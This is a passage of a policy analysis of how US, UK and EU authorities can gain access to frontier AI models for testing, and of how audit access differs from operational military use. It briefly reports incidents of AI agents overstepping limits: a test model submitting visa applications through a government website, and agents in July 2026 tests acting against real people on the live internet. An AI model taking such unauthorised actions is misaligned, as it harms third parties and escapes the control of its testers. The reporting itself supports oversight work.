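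In principle, a secure enclave could protect both sides' secrets. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer would load the weights into it, the government would load its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale, and current enclaves require all the parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves also wouldn't have prevented the July incident, because they prevent information from leaking but don't restrict an agent with an open internet connection.

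When handing over access is impractical, a developer can run the test itself and let outsiders review the methods and evidence. OpenAI has done this and hopes to do more. This approach removes most of the hazards above, but it relies on the developer to run the test honestly.

### What the public knows about the terms

Much of what outsiders know about the British arrangements comes from accounts of particular tests. AISI confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The incident reports show that it can switch off classifiers and may use its own machines. The reports don't show how long it keeps its access or transcripts, or whether the developers may inspect either.

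In the United States, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, but the announcement did not include their text. It describes testing before and after release, the use of versions with reduced safeguards, work in classified environments and participation by evaluators from other agencies. NIST also said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The announcement does not set time limits, name the other agencies or specify what they may do with a model besides evaluate it.

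The text of the June order goes further, making access to a covered model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. This list matches the hazards fairly well, and the word "use" could support limiting the purposes of access. But the order doesn't define any of these requirements, and it doesn't mention removing safeguards or what happens to the government's access after the 30 days.

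The framework that officials drew up under the order may answer these questions. Companies that met with the White House in August agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the continued lack of a public definition of a covered model and of published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

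An agency has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, and perhaps its threshold too, since a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it. The case for secrecy seems weaker for the rules on how long the agency may keep a model, who may query it and for what purpose. Publishing those rules would help an attacker little, and without seeing them, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has agreed to an audit or to something broader.

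## What access can governments legally demand?

The European Commission can order a developer to open its model for evaluation and can fine it for refusing. American and British testing bodies have no comparable power. Their access is voluntary, so a developer can refuse without breaking the law, though it may still lose contracts or goodwill.

### The American testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do and creates few duties that a court would enforce. If either company had stopped providing access, the institute could have complained but could not have fined it.

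By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the new terms reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, so a change in policy was enough to change the terms of testing, without a new law. NIST also says the agreements were drafted with the "flexibility" to respond quickly to advances in AI. That is sensible when models change every few months, but it probably also makes it harder for a developer to argue from the text that a new request falls outside the agreement.

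### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's Executive Order 14409 gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access.

The director of the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models are "covered", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the government's civilian cyber-defence agency. Coverage depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

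Being covered creates no duty by itself. The order describes things that developers "would be able to" do:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early

The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage that follows the 30 days, so a developer that follows every step could keep its customers waiting well over a month.

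Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 can be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit is narrow because it covers only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged. Ten days after the order, for example, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models under export-control law, which doesn't depend on the framework.

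Under another clause in section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Presidents put this clause in most executive orders. Here it means that if a government tester leaked a developer's secrets, the developer couldn't sue over the order's promise of "appropriate" protection for intellectual property. It would need to rely on a separate agreement with the agency or some other law.

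The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the criteria for which models the order covers are classified, so developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and nobody outside government can comment on them as they would on an ordinary regulation. The firm adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

The order contains no penalty for a developer that stays out. However, the lawyers Levi and colleagues warn that such a company may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner itself. Ropes & Gray expects a slower effect, with the voluntary practice gradually becoming a standard of care. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital and the hospital sued the developer for negligence, the court would consider what careful developers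 normally do. If every rival gave the government 30 days with its models and this developer didn't, it would start the case at a disadvantage, even though it had broken no law.

The choice of trusted partners may also be less of a joint decision than the order suggests. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on one unnamed source, that a programme called Gold Eagle would let the government decide which partners get access to new models. The order created Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It gives Gold Eagle no authority over a developer's customers, so if the report is right, practice has already gone beyond the order's text.

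### The framework nobody outside has read

Officials finished the framework on time and said it was designed "with AI developers". However, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Companies that weren't invited might have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they hadn't read.

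Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government has never named a statute that authorises the framework. It also cites a White House official who told reporters in early August that the administration had no plans to "broadcast" the text merely because it wasn't classified.

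The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter in which the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies in the case, withheld every record it had found, 30 documents totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that this came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. An index of the withheld documents lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft executive order from May. The draft includes a discussion of legal authorities, so the government did consider its legal basis.

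The office cited three exemptions from disclosure for the framework. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the text afterwards or the remark was imprecise. Exemption 5 also looks open to challenge, because Protect Democracy alleges that officials shared the framework with selected companies. A judge may still order the office to release some of it.

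Developers can refuse, but they, their investors and their customers need to see the framework's secret text to know what refusing means. A voluntary framework could still be hard to leave, for instance if a developer that joined had to seek approval before changing its release date. No public information shows whether the framework contains such a term.

### The incident reports demanded in October

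In October 2026 the administration began using much firmer language. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials President Trump appointed on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, learned that a test model from Anthropic had submitted visa applications through the State Department's public website. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports, citing other outlets, that the model submitted 19 applications in August and one in May, and that the department processed none of them.

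Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group told AI companies "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. It described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News notes that the statement did not specify how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report.

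There are good reasons to doubt that this was a legal duty. A group of officials can't create a binding rule without a statute, and the reports of the announcement mention none. According to Stan, the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. In an interview two days later, covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), the group's chair, Jay Clayton, used the visa incident to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting. The group would have little reason to consider this if reporting were already mandatory.

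Reporting is also optional under federal guidance from the same autumn. NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in which an agent acts against its operator's rules during training or testing. The practices include notifying the government, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten as voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary.

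A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the group's vice chairs, pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws. The June order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main computer-crime statute mostly requires intent, so a prosecutor would struggle to prosecute a developer whose agent entered someone's network by accident, but concealing the break-in could make the developer's position much worse.

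States can fill some of this gap. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but receiving a report does not entitle the office to obtain or test the model.

### What the European Commission can compel

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission two powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission would normally use the milder one first. Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation the Act requires developers to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

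Article 92 covers access to the model itself. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- The information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act.
- The office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from one of the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

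Before evaluating a model, the Commission must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel. This matters because few officials know how to test a frontier model.

The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model, so it gives roughly the black-box access that a customer has. The rest of the phrase covers much more. It doesn't mention weights, trained refusals or classifiers, but a version without safeguards seems to fit within "further appropriate technical means" if the Commission can explain why the evaluation needs one. A developer could reply that the demand is disproportionate, which is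 a general ground for challenging EU measures. An inspector would have a strong case for a version that never refuses when investigating how much damage a stolen copy could do, but a weak one when studying how the model refuses bomb-making questions.

Before it requests access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. Many disputes will probably end at this stage, since the developer may prefer handing over a test report to giving access to a model.

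Article 101 supplies the penalty. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer intentionally or negligently

- breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- ignores a request for information, or answers it misleadingly
- refuses access for an evaluation
- disobeys an order to fix a problem or to restrict or withdraw the model

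The fixed sum matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Developers can't refuse access on the ground that their code is secret. Article 78 instead requires the Commission and anyone working for it to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code.

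The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including fines, only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission has used Articles 91 and 92 since August 2026, because it can request documents from a developer without making the request public. A fine in the first few months would be surprising, given the steps that have to come before it. For now, the powers are best judged by their text and by what developers do to avoid them.

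The EU's powers also have a gap that the voluntary American scheme doesn't, because the AI Act regulates models that developers place on the EU market. The Act doesn't give the AI Office routine access to each model before release, and it is unclear whether the office could demand access to a model that a developer uses only inside its own company in California. American testers can get a model weeks before anyone else if the developer agrees. The AI Office doesn't need that agreement, but it may have to wait until the model is on sale.

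The Act excludes AI systems that companies sell or agencies use *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves member states responsible for their own national security. A model that a developer sells to banks and schools is still covered if an army uses it too. But the Act doesn't cover a system built on that model and used only for choosing targets, which is among the most dangerous official uses of AI. Although the AI Office has the strongest legal right in Europe to examine frontier models, it couldn't use Article 92 to inspect such a system.

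### Access by agreement in Britain

UK AISI has done some of the deepest government testing of closed models, although Parliament has never given it the power to require that testing, enter a developer's premises, demand a model or delay a release. Levi and colleagues nevertheless describe the British arrangement as giving government a more institutionalised role than the American framework does.

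The institute has no legal power to demand access, so it has to be useful to developers. Its experts attack their safeguards for free, and as a respected outside body it can confirm what they claim. But a developer can end the arrangement at any time, or an outsider can, as the Trump administration tried to do when it asked American companies not to share unreleased models with the institute.

British regulators do have compulsory powers for other purposes. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can demand information and carry out compulsory assessments of how an organisation handles personal data. The maximum fine for refusing is £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers would help a regulator find out whether a developer trained its model on medical records, but not whether the model can write a computer virus.

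### What a developer could argue in an American court

To test a model without its developer's consent, an American agency would need a legal power to compel access, and the developer would have several defences. These defences matter less once the developer has signed an access agreement, because consenting to a search waives most objections to it within the agreed limits. This gives developers another reason to get the purpose and time limit in writing.

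The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck down the ordinance by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment.

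If Congress let CAISI demand any unreleased model within 48 hours, with a criminal penalty for delay and no chance to object, a developer would have a good argument that *Patel* forbids the law. But Congress could fix the problem fairly easily. In *Patel* the Court suggested that an administrative subpoena, which an official can issue without a judge, would be enough if the owner could ask for a review before complying. A court will generally enforce such a demand if it is relevant, specific and not too burdensome. *Patel* therefore gives a developer the right to a hearing, which may delay an inspection, but no right to refuse inspection permanently.

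The government can also inspect "closely regulated" industries without a warrant or a prior hearing if the law sets sufficiently clear limits. The Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. This exception depends on heavy regulation as well as danger. The government could argue that frontier models are at least as dangerous as junkyards, but the administration's own order disclaims any licensing scheme. Four justices dissented in *Patel*, however, and the government's case would be considerably stronger if a future Congress licensed frontier models.

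A legal power to inspect what a developer already has doesn't obviously include a power to make it produce a version of a model without safeguards. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help it unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the matter. A developer that had to retrain a model to remove its refusals could make a similar objection. That objection would be much weaker if the developer already had a version without refusals, as is often the case.

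#### Trade secrets

A closed model's weights are valuable partly because competitors can't copy them, and they would probably count as a trade secret in most states. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on government demands for such secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to sell pesticides. The agency could then disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

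The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. Whether it owed Monsanto anything depended on what the law had promised when the company handed over each set of data:

- From 1972 to 1978 the statute promised confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking.
- After 1978 the statute told companies how the agency might use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway, to get permission to sell, had accepted the terms.
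- Before 1972 there was no such promise, and Monsanto had no reasonable basis for expecting one.

An explicit promise of confidentiality is therefore valuable to developers. Later cases make the rest less certain. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes, even though the companies knew about the law and could have stopped selling there. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins isn't a special government benefit that a farmer must give up property to obtain. A court might see selling a chatbot the same way, or it might decide that a model able to attack power grids is closer to a pesticide.

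*Monsanto* also gives developers limited protection against access itself, because the usual remedy is compensation paid afterwards. The harm in the case came from disclosure and from use on behalf of competitors. A confidential test by government scientists, who then delete the information they obtained, involves neither. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal statute, punishes federal employees for disclosing business secrets without legal authority, but not for viewing them.

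#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president secure supplies for national defence, is the existing US law that could most plausibly compel developers to give the government access. President Biden's administration used it in January 2024 to make some developers report "vital information", including the results of their own safety tests, before releasing their models. The rule didn't make them hand over a model. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) notes that industry groups objected and that the Commerce Department wouldn't say which companies had to comply. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on this use of the Act.

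The argument for a wider reading starts from the Act's information power, which allows the president to demand reports, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony where "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. This power specifically covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A government that relies on frontier models to find security flaws in its networks could plausibly argue that it needs to know how good those models are.

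However, the Act is about obtaining supplies. A permanent duty on developers to submit every new model, including ones the government has no plan to buy, looks more like a licensing system that Congress never passed. The Supreme Court has become reluctant to find powers of great economic importance in old, general wording. The power to demand information also has limits. Before starting an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and check that no other agency already has the data, for example in CAISI's test results.

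The Act also lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers. Commerce Department rules allow a company to reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so a developer that had never provided a model without safeguards could use this defence against an order for one. The defence might be weaker for a developer that regularly sends such models to government testers, though that developer could argue that lending a model for a test isn't the same as selling it as a product.

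Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so a developer would first check that they were still in force. If they were, wilfully refusing an information demand could bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

### Who can require what

| Body | What it can require | From whom | Penalty for refusing |
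|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Nothing without consent | Developers that sign agreements | None |
| NSA and other agencies under the June order | Nothing; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | Developers of covered models | None in the order, but possible loss of contracts and partner status |
| Super Intelligence Force | Demands incident reports, without naming a statute | All AI companies | None specified |
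| US president, under the Defense Production Act | Reports and inspections needed to administer the Act; its reach over AI is contested | Any company | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| European Commission | Documents, information and model access, including source code | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
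| UK AISI | Nothing without consent | Developers that agree to testing | None |
| UK Information Commissioner | Information and assessments about personal data only | Organisations that handle personal data | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher |

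## How does audit access differ from operational military use?

A government with audit access tests a model to learn what the model can do or whether its safeguards work. In operational use, an agency uses the model to do part of its own work, such as analysing intercepted messages, choosing targets or breaking into a foreign network. A tester and a military hacker might send the same request to the same version of a model and get the same attack program back, but the tester only needs to know that the model could write the program, while the hacker needs the program to carry out an operation.

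An audit can be distinguished from a military operation by what it is meant to produce. An audit produces knowledge about the model, while an operation uses the model to produce an effect in the world, such as a disabled radar or a name on a watch list. If someone kept every fact learned about the model and destroyed everything else it had produced, the audit would still have served its purpose, but the operation would have failed.

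| | Audit access | Operational use |
|---|---|---|
| User | Scientists and security testers | Analysts, military hackers, commanders and their staff |
| Setting | A simulated network or other test environment | Live networks, real intelligence, the battlefield |
| Duration | Usually days or weeks | As long as the mission lasts, possibly years |
| Scale | A small team, with as many runs as the measurement needs | Potentially thousands of staff, every day |
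| Outputs | Testers score them and keep a record | Staff act on them |
| Who suffers from an error | Mostly people who rely on a misleading result; outsiders if containment fails | Targets, people under surveillance, bystanders, the agency's own troops |
| Safeguards lifted, and why | Refusals and classifiers for the hazard being tested, because they hide ability | Whatever blocks the mission, which may include parts of the usage policy |
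| Who answers for the result | The testing body, for the conduct and accuracy of the test | Commanders and agency heads, for what their people did with the model |

Real cases differ from these typical ones. In AISI's July 2026 tests, agents acted against real people on the live internet, although the institute only wanted to take a measurement. The tests were a badly contained audit, but they would have become an operation if AISI had wanted the agents' actions.

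### Why consent to one doesn't cover the other

A developer can give testers a version without safeguards and refuse to give the armed forces one for operational use without contradicting itself. If a model misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred, it will make about ten mistakes in a test with 1,000 pictures, and the testers will record them. In a targeting system that handles 1,000 vehicles, each of those ten mistakes could kill someone. A developer worried about targeting errors has a good reason to want the test, since it may show that the model isn't reliable enough to use.

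The two requests also concern different safeguards. A tester needs the developer to switch off technical protections but can leave the usage policy in force, whereas the Pentagon wanted the policy changed. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reports that the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its Claude models available for "all legal purposes", and that Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In the same month that it was refusing these uses, Anthropic was cooperating with testers. The Commerce Department's testing centre had access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was keeping from the public because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

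Operational use requires a developer to trust the user's judgement about whom to watch or attack, usually without ever learning what the user decided, whereas an audit requires it to trust testers only to contain the model for a few weeks. A sceptic could reply that a developer willing to trust officials with a model that never refuses has already accepted the main danger, and that its objection to operational use is really political. This is partly right, because a malicious official could misuse either kind of access.

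Other industries make the same distinction. Pfizer has to show regulators the doses at which its drugs become dangerous, yet in 2016 it barred distributors from supplying its drugs for executions. Officials in states with the death penalty could answer that voters and courts had already settled whether executions were lawful. The American government makes a similar argument about AI.

### Who should decide what is lawful

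President Trump set out that argument three days after the June executive order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum tells national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system their personnel depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use.

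The case for letting the government, rather than developers, set the rules for military use is fairly strong. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but nobody elected the people who write a developer's usage policy. If every developer wrote its own rules, what a soldier could do with a model would depend on which company had won the contract. A company could also change its rules while a unit was relying on the model in combat.

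On the other side, "lawful" can include uses that Congress never considered, and voters can't easily judge operations that the government keeps secret. The authority to decide which uses are lawful also isn't the same as a right to buy from a particular seller. An agency loses less when a supplier refuses if it can switch to another. The memorandum asks agencies to use diverse suppliers, and Cyber Command, which runs the American military's network defence and hacking, is building systems that can swap models regardless of vendor or country, according to Axios.

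The government's argument therefore seems strongest against a developer that turns off a system after troops depend on it, and weakest against one that states its limits before signing. Access can also be interrupted for reasons other than a vendor's decision. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute over export restrictions, which the administration later lifted.

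Even if the government is entirely right about operational use, that doesn't mean test access includes it. The White House memorandum lists "operational imperatives" and "test and evaluation arrangements" as separate reasons for granting a waiver, which lets an agency keep working for up to a year with a company whose contracts it would otherwise have to end. An agency could therefore stop using a company's models in its missions and continue testing them.

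### Cases that are hard to classify

An army that buys a targeting system will test it before giving it to a unit. The memorandum requires such testing and calls for a plan that includes an "AI test range". Like audits, these acceptance tests produce knowledge, but they answer a narrower question. An audit examines what a model could do in anyone's hands, while an acceptance test checks whether a particular system does a particular job well enough with the settings it will have in the field. An army has little reason to run an acceptance test unless it plans to use the system. A developer that has agreed to that use should expect to help with the test, and one that has ruled it out can reasonably refuse.

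The NSA is harder to classify because it both tests models and uses them. Ropes & Gray call it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency, not a civilian one, in charge of evaluating commercial models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing. The NSA's hackers can tell whether a model's attack would work, but they also have the most use for the attack. A developer that objects can decline to share its model before release, but as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) points out, it can't opt out of the NSA's decision on whether the model is "covered".

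When an agency both tests models and uses them in missions, the account staff used, what they used the model on and who received the output are better evidence of whether a session was a test than the agency's name. If the agency runs its tests and missions through the same accounts on the same network, its own lawyers may struggle to tell them apart afterwards.

In June 2026 an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure American government systems during a testing exercise with intelligence agencies. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that the model found some of them within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, which he attributed to the NSA's director, that the tool "broke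 into almost all of our classified systems". The official's account is more precise and probably safer to rely on.

The exercise was called a test, but mainly it tested the networks. The agencies wanted a list of the networks' weaknesses, not a score for Mythos. Judged by its purpose, scanning real networks to repair them is operational use, even though it is defensive and the network's owner agrees to it. Developers have little reason to object to such use. Anthropic offered the model for this kind of work through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The June order provides for both auditing and operational use, since, as Levi and colleagues note, agencies, rural hospitals and local utilities may get covered models for their own defence.

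A more troubling case arises when a test turns up a flaw in software that people use. The flaw is evidence that the model can find such flaws, but it is also valuable in itself. The testers could report it to the software's maker, which may make millions of users safer, or pass it to colleagues who break into foreign computers. If they pass it on to those colleagues, the government has made operational use of the test, even if the colleagues never use the model. An agreement therefore has to restrict what officials may do with the model's outputs as well as with the model itself.

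The United States has a general procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The process includes officials other than the hackers, but it doesn't give the developer a say, and a decision to keep the flaw secret can be lawful.

Reported NSA work with Mythos comes close to this case. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency has used Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Evaluating that ability is a measurement, but a list of real weaknesses in a Chinese network would be just as useful to an attacker whatever the agency called the exercise. The NSA could have measured much of the same ability on a simulated copy of such a network, without producing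 a list that anyone could act on.

A test copy that an agency keeps after the test is also ambiguous. The agency might want it for a fair comparison with next year's models, which is still an audit. Keeping it past the agreed date breaks the agreement, but it becomes operational use only when someone uses the copy for a mission. The developer could not see that happen on a classified network. The temptation to use the copy this way should fade with time, at least for hacking, because an agency could soon download a model about as good without breaking any agreement. AISI found that open models were only months behind closed ones.

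### How test access could turn into operational use

A shift from auditing to operational use would probably begin with a convenient request rather than a decision to deceive the developer. Suppose a team has 30 days with an unreleased model and has built good tools around it. In the third week, another office has an urgent problem with a foreign network and asks the team to take a quick look using the model. The model is already running on a suitable machine, and it doesn't refuse the task. The request may be lawful and may even save lives. The team agrees, and the next office to ask can cite this case as a precedent.

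Some of the transfer from auditing to operations could happen even if no one uses the audit access for anything but testing. Testers try hard to draw out the model's full abilities, so by the end they know which instructions and tools make it hack best. Once the model is on sale, an operational team could get access through an ordinary contract and use the same methods. This is hard to prevent, and a ban on applying any lesson from a test would also stop the government from using what it learned to defend itself.

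The memorandum could add to the pressure. It directs agencies to share adopted AI technologies across missions where possible, and to set up joint "data and model exchanges" on several secure networks. These provisions concern models for missions, but they do not expressly exempt a copy that an agency received for testing.

During an audit, the developer can cut off access when the time is up. The memorandum's policy, however, is that no company should be able to cut off systems that personnel depend on. If an agency begins to rely on its test access for real work, officials could argue that this policy now applies and the developer must give up its ability to cut off access. This is an inference from the text, and no public case shows an agency making the argument. The risk is still a good reason to keep tests and missions under separate agreements with separate accounts.

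Those separate accounts would help most if they worked only with simulated targets and if the developer, or someone both sides trust, could read the logs. Testers would also need a rule on who should be told about any real flaws they find. These measures wouldn't stop a determined intelligence agency that holds the weights, but they would make it much harder to casually grant the quick favour in the third week.

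### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

The best-known example of a government using an inspection body for intelligence is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The UN Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq hid things from the inspectors, so UNSCOM came to depend on other governments for equipment, experts and intelligence.

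UNSCOM's leaders knew about one eavesdropping operation, in which inspectors used commercial scanners to pick up the radio traffic that Iraqi security services used when they moved or hid weapons. Scott Ritter, who ran the programme, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that the recordings went by satellite to Bahrain, where the CIA decrypted and interpreted them and sent back the results. The security services also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings contained much that had nothing to do with weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy the relevant part and kept the rest. According to press reports in January 1999, information gathered this way had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

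Control of the operation also shifted. In an archived press report from the Global Policy Forum, Ritter said his team would "dump" anything it learned about Hussein's personal safety. He said the United States took over the operation in March 1998, after pressing British and Israeli intelligence to stop supporting it. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, approved.

Another operation was hidden from the inspectors' leaders. From March 1996, with Iraq's agreement, UNSCOM sent pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad through a chain of radio relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. These communications had little to do with banned weapons, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in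 the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, but thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely. They also wanted a source that didn't depend on a multinational body. The CIA told Butler's American deputy about the operation so that UNSCOM's staff wouldn't interfere, but it didn't tell Butler or his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus.

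The evidence for the hidden antennas is good but not conclusive. Gellman relied on documents and on government employees who spoke anonymously. Ekeus found the story hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. But spokesmen for the White House, the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department would no longer repeat the government's earlier categorical denial. Jason Vest and Wayne Madsen (1999) noted in The Village Voice that accounts of other operations that winter contradicted each other about which agencies had taken part and how.

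That article's claim that the revelations "killed" UNSCOM is too simple. Iraq had stopped the inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring in October, months before the main stories appeared. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the stories made the accusation much harder to dismiss when the Security Council was trying to restart the work. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel then recommended using UN employees where possible instead of experts on loan from governments, and using the monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions. The Council on Foreign Relations describes UNSCOM's successor as a weaker body that at first couldn't share classified information with intelligence agencies. This protection had a drawback, because UNSCOM's inspectors had needed outside intelligence to find hidden weapons.

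The part of the recordings that the United States kept is the closest parallel with AI. Legitimate access produced extra material, and the agency that processed this material had its own use for it. A tester who keeps a working attack on real software is in a similar position.

The comparison with UNSCOM fails in three respects. The United States was spying on Iraq, the party under inspection, while a government that misused a test model would usually be using it against someone other than the developer. The temptation to misuse a model is also greater, because whoever examines it can use it, whereas UNSCOM's inspectors couldn't fire the missiles they counted. Finally, American intelligence had to deceive an international body, but the NSA wouldn't need to infiltrate its own testing programme.

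Iraq accepted inspections after losing a war and risked bombing if it refused them, whereas an American developer can go to court or decline to submit its next model. The State Department's spokesman argued in 1999 that Iraq set no precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. AI testing is also voluntary, which is a reason for more caution, because developers can withdraw as soon as they stop trusting it.

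### Whether this has happened with an AI model

No public source documents a government turning test access to an AI model into operational use without the developer's consent. People are most likely to cite the NSA's work with Mythos. In April 2026, Geo News' *Why is NSA using Anthropic's ‘Mythos' despite Pentagon ban?* reported that the agency was using Mythos to scan its own networks for flaws. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, citing the Financial Times, reported that by June the agency was using the model "for offensive cyber operations", with about six Anthropic engineers on site to guide the work and adapt the model.

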